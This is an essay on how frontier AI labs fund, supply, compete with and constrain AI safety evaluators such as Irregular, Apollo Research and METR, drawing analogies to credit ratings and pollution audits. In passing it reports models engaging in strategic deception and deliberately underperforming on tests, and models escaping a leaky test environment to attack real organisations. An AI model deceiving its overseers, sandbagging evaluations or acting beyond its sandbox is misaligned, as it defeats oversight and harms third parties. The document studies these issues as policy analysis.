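# Frontier AI labs as customers, investors and competitors of safety startups

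## How safety firms come to depend on a few AI labs

AI safety startups sell evaluation, red teaming, interpretability, monitoring or guardrails for AI systems. Much of their work concerns the models of a few frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. These labs are natural customers for safety work. They also invest in the startups, supply the models that many of the startups' products run on, release competing tools and sometimes buy the startups. One lab may have several of these relationships with the same startup. Nonprofit evaluators, which do similar work but have no shareholders, avoid some of these ties, though they still need the labs to give them access.

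### What safety startups sell

Evaluation means running a model through tasks to measure what it can do, such as breaking into a computer network, or what it tends to do, such as misleading its user. Irregular, for example, measures how well models can carry out cyberattacks. In red teaming, testers try to make a system fail, perhaps by wording a forbidden request so that the model answers it anyway. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the labs, lists Gray Swan and Haize Labs among the specialists that probe safeguards for this weakness.

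Goodfire is a startup working on interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Apollo Research, an evaluator that tests models for deception, also offers Watcher, a monitoring product. Monitoring software checks a system in use and flags anything that looks wrong, which matters most for agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. Lakera built its business on guardrails, software around a model that checks inputs, outputs or actions and blocks those that break a policy. A guardrail is often built around a safety classifier, a smaller model that labels text or images as allowed or disallowed.

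Evaluators depend on the labs as customers more than guardrail vendors do. Only a lab can commission a test of a model it has not yet released, but any bank or hospital with a public chatbot may want a guardrail or a monitor. Guardrail vendors are more exposed to competition from the labs, because a lab can write similar software and ship it with its model.

### Why so few labs matter

Outsiders can examine an unreleased model only if its developer gives them access. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, write that the labs largely decide what gets tested, who tests it, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results. They conclude that independent evaluation depends on the goodwill of a few companies. Several of them work for evaluation organisations and would gain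 from a different arrangement, and *Frontier AI Auditing* has many authors in the same position. However, the labs' own documents support their account of the basic facts of access.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compiles the commitments in the labs' safety frameworks. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies provide for outside evaluation "as appropriate", while OpenAI's framework commits it to work with third parties "when available and feasible". These commitments are too vague for a startup to plan a year's revenue around, and laws requiring outside testing are only beginning to appear.

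Even invited evaluators usually have little access. Charnock and colleagues write that most outside tests run through an API, the interface through which programs send requests to a model and receive its answers. Brundage and colleagues add that early access rarely begins more than a few weeks before launch, and that testing time sometimes shrinks to days. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), some of the worst risks arise inside the company, long before any release. Evaluators who want to study those risks need staff-level access, and therefore a closer relationship with the lab.

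Labs have their own reasons to buy outside assessments. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), lists three: to confirm the developer's claims, add methodological independence, and supplement in-house expertise. A lab that wants expertise may be content with a private report, but one that wants credibility needs to name the evaluator publicly and convince readers that the evaluator could have reached an unfavorable conclusion.

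### Five roles and their levers

A lab that pays a startup for tests, tools or research has leverage because it can end the contract or decline to renew it. The damage to the startup depends on customer concentration, the degree to which a company's revenue comes from a few buyers. A firm that gets its revenue from three labs cannot absorb the loss of one the way a firm with five hundred clients can. Brundage and colleagues give an example from financial auditing, tracing scandals such as Enron to auditors who drew most of their revenue from a few large clients.

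A second difficulty arises when the customer is also the party being evaluated. Economists call this "issuer-pays", after the bond market, where the company that issues a bond chooses and pays the agency that rates it. Kalkar and colleagues apply the term to AI evaluation, arguing that if labs can choose among evaluators, an evaluator that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues see the same danger and note that the bias may be unconscious. They also acknowledge that there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work, and recommend no particular payment model.

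A lab that owns part of a startup is a strategic investor, meaning it has a business interest in the company beyond the return on its shares. It can influence the startup through its shareholder vote, and sometimes through a board seat or a contractual veto over a new funding round or a sale. Lab ownership can also complicate a startup's work for other labs. Anthropic is an investor in Goodfire, which OpenAI chose in November 2026 as one of four outside assessors, as Mowshowitz reported in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). AEF-1, a standard from an association of evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluation. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the standard requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but does not expressly forbid control by one.

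A lab is a supplier when a startup needs its models, either to run a product or to have something to test. The lab can cut off access, slow it down, or change its price and terms. Platform risk is the danger that a supplier will do one of these things or enter the startup's market itself. Much of the harm can be unintended. Brundage and colleagues list problems that evaluators face, including very low limits on the number of requests, models that change during a test and so spoil the earlier results, and providers that quietly substitute a weaker version when their servers are busy. The labs' release plans also matter to customers. Hornstein, in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*, reported that the two labs' pledges to slow AI development had unsettled some of the startups that buy from them.

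Free access carries the same risk as paid access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examines who controls the resources behind AI evaluations in Africa and in joint tests by government institutes. It classifies resources by whether the provider can withdraw them at its own discretion. A philanthropic grant counts as the evaluator's own for as long as it runs, while credits for free use of a company's models or computers give the evaluator only partial control. For evaluators, the most precarious resource is access to a lab's next model. A lab can leave a firm off the access list for its next release without breaking a contract or giving a reason, and Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot address this power at all.

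A lab competes with a startup when it offers something that does the same job. Its strongest move is to give the substitute away, which it can afford because it earns its money on the model and a free safety tool makes the model easier to sell. The result may be commoditization, in which a product becomes interchangeable with cheap or free ones and its price falls towards its cost. Labs are moving in this direction. *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar* (Dotan, Weber and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic pushing into cyber-defence tools, and Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic set up a full-service evaluation practice with the consulting firm Accenture. *Build Where AI Labs Can’t Follow* (Beliūnas, 2026) predicts that the labs will absorb every product that improves whenever their models do. That is one newsletter writer's forecast about AI startups in general,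 and safety firms may differ because a customer who distrusts a lab may not want the lab's own software to check the lab's model.

Finally, a lab can influence a startup as a potential acquirer, through the price it offers. It can set that price with unusual confidence if it already buys from the startup, supplies it and knows how the startup would fare against a free rival. The prospect of a sale can matter before anyone makes an offer, because founders who hope a lab will buy them, as one bought the testing company Promptfoo, have a reason not to embarrass that lab. Bak-Coleman makes a similar point about individuals with an invented case in which an evaluator receives a generous job offer from the company he is assessing.

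### How much testing comes from outside

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), gives the best available count of who tests the labs' models. It draws on 75 public system cards, the documents that labs publish with a new model to report its tests and safeguards. The researchers traced every evaluation that the cards cite to the organisation behind it, and then to that organisation's funders. They mapped 519 evaluations, about seven per card.

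Of these, 68% were internal, meaning that the lab tested its own model. That leaves roughly 166, a little over two per card. There is little outside testing, and the same evaluators recur from one developer to the next. Some evaluators get part of their money from a developer whose models they help evaluate. Because labs run most evaluations themselves, a startup that sells evaluations competes mainly with the labs' own staff.

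Funding also comes repeatedly from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and it is significantly more concentrated than random allocation would produce. This is a weak test, because a few donors provide much of the grant money in most fields. Still, when several evaluators share a funder, a change in that funder's priorities can hurt all of them at once. Philanthropic funding does not convince everyone that evaluators are independent, either. Bak-Coleman argues that members of the AI Evaluator Forum have substantial ties to the AI industry through wealthy donors, their foundations and the movement of staff.

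The study can map only what evaluators and funders disclose, as its abstract acknowledges. According to Brundage and colleagues, Google DeepMind often mentions outside testing without naming the testers, and other work may never reach a system card. These gaps would make outside testing look less common than it is, so the 68% may be somewhat too high. Undisclosed payments would make the evaluators look less dependent on the labs than they are, so the overlap between funders and developers may be larger than the map shows. A simple count also gives a quick benchmark run the same weight as weeks of investigation.

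Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, publishes a list of its paying clients, though it may omit engagements under $30,000. According to the list, OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and Google DeepMind paid for model evaluations and for a test of its AI co-mathematician on FrontierMath. Few commercial startups publish anything comparable.

Labs also choose what goes into their system cards. The essay *The AI Eval Political Economy* points out that developers can amplify particular findings through the access they grant and the results they feature. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* compared 186 release reports by developers with 248 third-party sources, and also drew on interviews with developers. It found that developers' own reporting on matters such as bias, privacy and environmental impact was sparse and often superficial. The two samples are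 not comparable in size or purpose, but a good deal of outside evaluation clearly never appears in system cards. Much of it needs no permission, because anyone can test a released product. Safety firms depend most on labs when their work requires a lab's private information.

### Survival, honesty and publicity

Whether a safety startup survives, whether its findings are honest, and whether the public sees them are separate questions, though debates about lab influence tend to conflate them. A guardrail company that loses its customers to a free tool has a commercial problem, even if it reported every result honestly. An evaluator with plenty of customers may be writing gentler reports than it should. Another may write a severe and accurate report that it must keep confidential under its contract.

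Adan and colleagues make a related distinction between three conditions for independent evaluation: freedom to judge and to communicate findings, the practical capability to run and repeat tests, and enough institutional continuity to keep going. They call these conditions "not interchangeable". An evaluator may be free to publish but rely on infrastructure it could lose next month, or have ample resources but be barred from publishing its conclusions. Their first condition combines judgement and communication, but for safety startups it helps to separate the two because they face different threats. Fear of losing the next contract affects what the evaluator writes, while a redaction right, which lets the assessed company remove confidential material before publication, limits what others can read.

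Of the three, survival is the easiest to observe, because the trade press reports when companies close, shrink or change hands. Honesty is harder to check. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) treats evaluation scores as stand-ins for qualities that consumers cannot assess directly. The market is therefore one for a credence good, a product whose quality the buyer has to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues say that evaluators "may face implicit pressure" to avoid findings that could cost them future access. They infer this from the incentives and do not document a case of an evaluator giving way. Refusing the labs' money does not remove the pressure. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, takes no payment from the labs for its evaluations but still has to ask them for access to their models.

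Labs and evaluators almost always work under confidential contracts negotiated case by case, as Brundage and colleagues note, and regulators and the public usually do not see the terms. When a system card contains no bad findings, readers often cannot tell whether the evaluator found none or the contract kept them out.

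## Irregular, Apollo Research and METR: testing for the labs, with and without their money

Irregular, Apollo Research and METR all tested OpenAI's model o3 before its release in April 2025. Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, measured how well the model could carry out cyberattacks. Apollo looked for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers did not intend, and METR measured how well the model could work without human help. OpenAI named all three in its answer to a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. They are funded very differently. Irregular is a company backed by venture capital, Apollo charges the labs and recently became a company, and METR accepts free use of the labs' models but none of their money.

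### Irregular

Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded Irregular in 2023. It builds simulated computer systems and lets unreleased models attack them, which gives a lab some idea of the damage a model could do if misused. In September 2025 it announced $80 million of funding, led by the venture firms Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that advised it, said the sum combined seed and Series A funding, normally the first two rounds a startup raises.

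Irregular (2025) wrote in its press release only that it had reached "millions in annual revenue". CNBC put its valuation at $450 million at the time, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026). Even if revenue was $9 million, the valuation was 50 times annual sales, so investors were betting on a much bigger market than the testing budgets of a few labs. A year later the firm was raising money again at a valuation of $1.5 billion, according to Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026). Thrive Capital and Greenoaks Capital were leading the round, which had not closed by late September.

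This capital gives Irregular some protection against the loss of a client. It had 50 employees in September 2026. If each costs $500,000 a year, which is only a guess, $80 million would cover about three years without sales. But investors who value a firm at $1.5 billion expect it to grow, and Nevo said Irregular's work for the major labs had expanded over the past year.

Irregular tests the labs' models, and Nevo told Globes that it also improves the models' defensive abilities and helps train them to be safer. If it does this for a model it also tests, it is partly evaluating its own work. Some of its work is public, including an assessment of GPT-5 and a paper with Anthropic on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The British government uses its framework for scoring cyber risks.

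In the summer of 2026, it emerged that Irregular's supposedly closed test environment had left models connected to the internet, and that some of them had attacked real organisations. Anthropic disclosed three such incidents. In one, its model uploaded a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents of their own. Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular would not say whether the fault had affected other clients. Google reported a case in September.

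In an interview for Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026), Nevo said that no client had left and that relations with them had grown stronger. A funding round gave him a reason to sound positive, but OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves announced in August that they would keep working with the firm. One likely reason is that they had few alternatives. The Frontier Model Forum writes that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, which gives those that can some bargaining power. It is less clear that the labs would be as forgiving of a damaging report. Irregular blamed the fault partly on the setup of its customers' own software, but it had not published anything that they wanted to keep private.

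### Apollo Research

Apollo began under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that handles a younger group's money and legal duties. In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose. It argued that a nonprofit would struggle to meet the growing demand for its research and evaluations. The investment firm 50Y led Apollo's seed round, and Apollo named no frontier lab among the investors. Philanthropy still funds some of Apollo's governance work and research.

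Apollo reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who must be independent of the company and its funders and may put its mission before other considerations. The board had three seats at the time, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, became the first mission director. The other two directors could overrule him on an ordinary majority vote.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out a policy, modelled on larger, well-established industries, of asking labs to pay a fair market price. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the outcome, and separate grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also keeps staff with a financial interest in a lab off that lab's evaluation. These rules would stop a lab from buying a stake in Apollo, but Apollo still has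 an incentive to seek repeat business because evaluation contracts bring in income.

Apollo gives no figure for that income in either document, but its record of evaluations is a rough substitute. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* lists 16 evaluations between August 2024 and July 2026: 12 of OpenAI's models, three of Anthropic's and one of Meta's. Contracts differ in size, so OpenAI may not supply three quarters of the revenue, but most of this published work would not exist without OpenAI.

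In May 2025 Apollo reported that an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. Anthropic used Apollo again four months later for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Apollo found the model deliberately underperforming on tests. In February 2026 Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic evidently did not drop Apollo after the first harsh result, which is encouraging, but this is one case, and the public record leaves out any findings that labs kept private. Criticism of an early snapshot may also be easier to accept, because the lab can still change the model before release.

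Apollo's business is now moving towards software. Its monitoring product, Watcher, is for companies that use coding agents. One part blocks an agent's undesirable actions or redirects the agent as it runs, and another analyses past runs. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), evaluations of current models are now the second priority in its scheming research, behind work on how scheming arises. If Watcher sells well to deployers, Apollo will depend less on the labs' evaluation budgets.

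The product also creates a new conflict of interest. Apollo Research's *From Research to Product* describes how, in September 2026, Apollo red-teamed Codex auto-review, part of the monitoring around OpenAI's coding agent, and then worked with OpenAI to fix the weaknesses. Apollo was looking for faults in a system that does a similar job to its own product, and OpenAI was the small company's paying customer, research partner and potential rival.

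### METR

METR is a nonprofit funded mainly by donations. Under its current policy it has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses "significant free tokens", meaning free use of their models, which it needs for evaluations and for its own research and engineering. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR publishes its main results, including a finding that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubled about every seven months over six years.

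METR has tightened its rules on donations. In a forum post, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, said METR was open to gifts from individual lab employees if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses all donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, according to its *Why donate?*. The earlier rule would have allowed people with shares in the labs to provide nearly half the funding of the organisation that tests the labs' models.

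Turning down this money makes it harder to pay for staff and tests. METR competes with the labs for staff, and Barnes wrote that steeply rising salaries there made recruitment harder. Tests are getting more expensive too. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, the head of EquiStamp, an evaluation company, described a request for a harder cybersecurity benchmark that would have required buying unpublished software vulnerabilities at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Ten of them could cost up to $1 million. A nonprofit that wants to run such tests without the labs' help has to find donors to pay for them.

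METR also depends on the labs for access. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies share their unreleased models voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said. He attributed short testing windows and limited access to the same problem. His account is useful because he has done this work and no longer has to ask the labs for anything, but he did not claim that METR had softened a report because of this pressure. Barnes wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave free access as an example.

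### What OpenAI pays for and what it lets testers publish

In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI says that it offers all its outside assessors payment, either in money or in credits for its models, and that some decline it. It also says that no payment depends on the results. A fee that is the same whatever the finding removes the most direct incentive to please the client. OpenAI had earlier told the Future of Life Institute only that it paid private consultants "in some instances".

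OpenAI keeps more control over publication. According to contract excerpts it has published, evaluators may use their work for research and academic publication only if the use is non-commercial, discloses no confidential information and has OpenAI's prior written approval. The ban on commercial use matters more to Irregular and Apollo, which sell products and services, than to METR.

The definition of confidential information is broad. It covers the terms of the contract and anything produced with a model version that is not public on the planned date of publication. Evaluators often test early snapshots, or "helpful-only" versions that OpenAI has trained to answer even harmful requests. The public never gets these versions, so results from them stay confidential after the launch unless OpenAI agrees to release those results. One excerpt ends the duty of secrecy after two years, except for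 trade secrets. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so other contracts may differ, and it agreed separate terms for the embedded assessments of November 2026.

OpenAI describes its review as a check on confidentiality and factual accuracy. But the clause that requires its approval does not limit its reasons for refusing, so an evaluator has to trust the company to keep to its stated purpose.

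OpenAI said in its survey answers that anyone who independently tests a released model may publish without asking. Results from before the release need approval, and OpenAI has the final say over what appears in its system cards. When it writes its own summary of an evaluator's findings, it shows the evaluator the text first. The longest continuous access it gave an outside evaluator before launch was more than two weeks but no more than three, with higher usage limits than ordinary customers get. In the same survey, xAI said it had commissioned no independent testing before release, and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI said it intended to share its model with evaluators but preferred not to name them.

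### METR's review of gpt-oss

An unpaid evaluator works under much the same publication terms, as METR did in 2025 when it reviewed OpenAI's safety tests for gpt-oss-120b. Anyone can download and retrain this open-weight model, so OpenAI's researchers tested how dangerous a malicious user could make it by retraining it themselves to be as good as possible at biology and cyberattacks. OpenAI asked METR and other outsiders to review the method, explaining that few organisations outside the major labs had the infrastructure to run such experiments on their own.

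The scope was narrow, and METR did not assess the model's capabilities as a whole or judge whether OpenAI should release it. OpenAI accepted suggestions for additional tests, or for ways to draw out more of the model's dangerous abilities, if its staff could carry them out within 14 business days. An earlier version of the guidelines had also invited suggestions on safeguards.

METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported that it had adopted nine. METR's own breakdown adds up to eight, perhaps because METR counted one as only partly addressed. OpenAI was more willing to change how it retrained the model than to add tests. By METR's count, it adopted five of the seven recommendations on retraining and two of the six for further evaluations and benchmarks.

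Several recommendations from people outside OpenAI concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. It mattered because it was the only one of four biology tests on which OpenAI's earlier model o3 had not beaten experts. Following the advice, OpenAI changed its safety experiment by adding training data made of biology protocols with deliberate errors and rerunning all its models on a corrected version of the test.

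METR had less success when it asked for clear criteria for rating a model's capability "High", the level in OpenAI's safety framework that matters for this decision. OpenAI replied that it made such judgements through "a holistic process". When METR asked again, OpenAI said that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biological and chemical risks, but it did not share them. Without them, METR could check how OpenAI had measured the danger but could not tell how much danger OpenAI would accept.

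METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its summary for approval. Its discussion of the missing criteria originally mentioned differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference because it considers unpublished drafts confidential. METR complied, wrote that its conclusions had not changed, and disclosed the cut in a footnote to the summary, published in October 2025, so readers could see where something was missing. METR's refusal of payment gave it no greater freedom over confidential material.

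### FrontierMath and late disclosure

The dispute over FrontierMath was more about money. Epoch AI released the benchmark in November 2024 but did not publicly disclose OpenAI's funding until 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about a quarter of the problems. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems for the benchmark had not known OpenAI was funding it.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, acknowledged in January 2025 that the group should have been more open. He said its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, but Epoch was holding back a set for independent checks. OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the material.

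None of this proves that o3's score was wrong. But contributors could not make an informed choice about working on a benchmark for OpenAI, and people who saw the early publicity could not take the company's role into account. Naming the funder in the first version of the paper would have prevented much of the trouble. Epoch now lists its paying clients, which is a better practice.

### What a harsh report could cost

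An invented firm makes it possible to put numbers on the pressure. Suppose that it earns $20 million a year, of which three labs provide 45%, 30% and 15%, or $9 million, $6 million and $3 million. Small clients pay the remaining $2 million. Economists measure concentration by squaring each client's share and adding up the results. The index runs from almost 0, for a firm with a great many tiny clients, to 1, for a firm with only one:

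0.45² + 0.30² + 0.15² = 0.2025 + 0.09 + 0.0225 = 0.315

Ten clients with 1% each would add only 0.001. A firm with six equal clients has an index of about 0.167, roughly half as much.

Suppose that a harsh report about the largest client raises the chance that it leaves within the year from 10% to 40%. The expected loss is that increase multiplied by the client's yearly payments, or 0.30 × $9 million = $2.7 million, which is 13.5% of the firm's revenue. If the firm had six equal clients instead, each would pay about $3.3 million, and the expected loss from the same report would be $1 million.

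The pressure also differs between clients of the same firm. A harsh report about the lab that pays $3 million would cost the firm only $0.9 million, slightly less than at the firm with six equal clients. A firm that gave in to these incentives would be more lenient with its largest client than with the smallest of the three labs. Someone comparing its reports might then conclude that the largest client had the safest models.

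This sum leaves out the effect on the firm's reputation with other buyers. A bank looking for a trustworthy evaluator might be impressed that the firm had criticised its biggest customer, while another lab might be put off. The loss is also greater if the client would have stayed for several years, or if the firm loses early access to models that it needs for its research. But a lenient report can ruin an evaluator if the model later does what the report ruled out.

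The 10% and 40% figures are also invented. Anthropic's return to Apollo after the findings on Claude Opus 4 suggests that the real increase may sometimes be small. Evidence from credit ratings and pollution audits gives a better idea of how assessors behave when the companies they assess pay them.

### Philanthropy as the alternative

An evaluator that refuses the labs' money usually turns to donors, and some large donors to AI safety have ties to Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's Series A round in 2021. He is also the source of a $548,000 grant to METR, which evaluates Anthropic's models, in the 2025 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)*. In November 2026 he was backing Sequent, a startup that looks for mathematical proofs that software obeys its safety rules, according to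 *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent* (Dina, 2026).

The newsletter essay *Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes another connection, between Anthropic and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), one of the largest funders of AI safety work. Coefficient Giving's co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. The essay reports no evidence that his job has influenced any grant. Its estimate that Coefficient Giving supplies 30% to 40% of the field's funding may be unreliable, because it gives the same $336 million total both for AI safety alone and for all causes.

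Donor money can be as concentrated as lab revenue. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety methods, reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, according to the same essay. Few companies would survive a comparable loss of sales, but the drop probably looks worse than it was, since charities often record a multi-year grant in the year they receive it. Redwood kept operating on its reserves.

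It is harder to show that these ties change evaluators' conclusions. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that SaferAI, a nonprofit that scores AI companies on their safety practices, has Tallinn as its main funder and an Anthropic researcher on its advisory board. SaferAI ranks Anthropic first, but it has lowered the company's score three times, from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. The cuts are evidence against simple favouritism, but they don't show whether Anthropic deserves first place.

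METR responds to such worries by having many donors, which makes losing any one of them less dangerous, and by disclosing in its assessments any conflict it cannot remove. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, as well as the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It has also begun to draw on public money, with support from Britain's AI Security Institute and a small contract to advise the European AI Office on risks from loss of control. Apollo charges for its work and takes investors' money for its product, so it needs fewer donations.

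## Credit ratings and pollution audits: what happens when the inspected company pays

There is too little public data on AI evaluators to show whether payment makes their reports more lenient. Economists have better data on bond ratings and pollution audits, where they can compare many verdicts with an independent measurement. In both industries, inspectors were more lenient when the inspected company hired them, though the bias was small in bond ratings and very large in pollution audits.

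### From investors to issuers

A credit rating is a grade, from AAA down to D, for how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. At first investors bought the ratings. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) repeats a suggestion that the agencies may have switched because the spread of cheap photocopying made it easy for subscribers to share ratings with people who had not paid. Since then the agencies have mostly given their ratings away and billed the issuer. In 2008 S&P charged corporate issuers up to 0.0425% of the sum borrowed for most transactions, with a minimum fee of $67,500.

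For four years, Moody's charged issuers while S&P still charged investors. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, isolated the effect of payment by comparing the grades that both agencies gave to the same corporate bonds, so a difference between the grades could not come from the bonds themselves. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. Once S&P charged issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. A change in the economy is an unlikely explanation, because it would normally have moved both agencies' ratings. S&P raised its grades only for bonds likely to bring higher fees and for bonds with weaker credit, whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade.

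S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a full category. In an earlier summary of the research, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) estimated that the rise lowered the interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, saving an issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that after the switch, agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to agencies paid by investors. This suggests that the higher ratings were better informed, perhaps because, as Becker and Milbourn note, agencies take account of a firm's private information only when the firm pays them. That information might well matter most for weak borrowers, but it is less clear why it would raise ratings in line with the expected fee. Being paid by issuers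 may have both given agencies better information and made them somewhat more favorable to those issuers.

Ratings are also biased when investors pay for them. In an experiment described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), participants who rated companies for investor clients favoured ratings that suited the client's position. This bias was weaker when the rated company had sophisticated investors who might notice it. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that competition for issuers' business inflates ratings but argues that removing this incentive would not by itself make them accurate.

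### Rating shopping

Rating shopping means collecting opinions from several agencies and publishing only the best. Companies that sell ordinary bonds can do little of this, because Moody's and S&P publish ratings for essentially every taxable corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, even if the issuer refuses to pay. The agencies can do so because these companies have to publish their accounts. But a bank that assembles a structured product, which is a security built out of a pool of mortgages or other loans, can prevent a rating by withholding the information an agency needs.

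A bank with a new mortgage security can therefore ask several agencies what grade each would give and pay for the highest. Investors see only that grade, so the published ratings will be too high even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies judge a security without bias, but make independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one step on the rating scale. An agency chosen in advance would be right on average. The highest of the three grades would on average be 0.85 of a step too high, and the higher of two grades 0.56 of a step. If the security is complicated enough to double the agencies' errors, the bias also doubles.

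A strict agency keeps losing sales, so it has a reason to loosen its criteria. Agencies that do so add real leniency to the statistical effect. Kalkar and colleagues describe this as the pattern before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that could not get an AAA from one agency went to another that would give it. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study by Griffin and Tang of complex debt securities called CDOs. The study found that a rating agency's surveillance team judged CDOs more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team did, and that the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades.

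More competition between agencies may make the problem worse. Becker and Milbourn studied the growth of a third agency, Fitch, whose share of ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, and where its share was higher, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings, which tracked bond yields less closely and predicted defaults less well. In one of their estimates, firms with low, "speculative" grades were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms with "investment" grades when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high. Becker and Milbourn think competition reduced the future profits that had given agencies a reason to protect their reputations. They do not blame shopping, because S&P and Moody's rated nearly all these bonds regardless.

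Other researchers dispute this. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) controlled for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. For structured products, *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall* found that new agencies gave higher ratings than established ones, with "suggestive evidence" that the established agencies became more generous as the new ones gained market share. For government bonds, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that S&P's and Moody's ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after DBRS, another rival, gained share. Adding inspectors evidently does not guarantee better inspections while the inspected party chooses the inspector.

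### The plan to assign raters

After the crisis, the US Senate voted to stop issuers of structured products from choosing their own rating agency. Under the "Franken Amendment", an independent body would have assigned an agency to each product. Congress weakened the plan in the final Dodd-Frank financial reform law of July 2010. According to the text in the U.S. Code (2010), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, had 24 months to study the idea. It then had to set up an assignment system "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate". Chapman's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*, a law firm's guide, explains that the SEC had to adopt the Senate's version unless it found that an alternative would serve the public better.

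The SEC delivered its study on 18 December 2012, almost five months after the deadline. The study weighed an assignment system against changes to an existing conflict-of-interest rule and other ways of paying the agencies, according to Orrick, another law firm. It recommended holding a roundtable. The section remains in the U.S. Code, but issuers still choose and pay their raters. Half a century after this arrangement began, a commissioner called it a "fundamental conflict of interest" in the SEC's *Statement on the Removal of References to Credit Ratings from Regulation M*. The SEC never tried independent assignment, so the history of bond ratings cannot show whether it works.

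### The Gujarat experiment

A test did take place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 its most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly environmental audit to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The plants hired and paid the auditors. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000. The low price alone suggested that many auditors were skipping some measurements.

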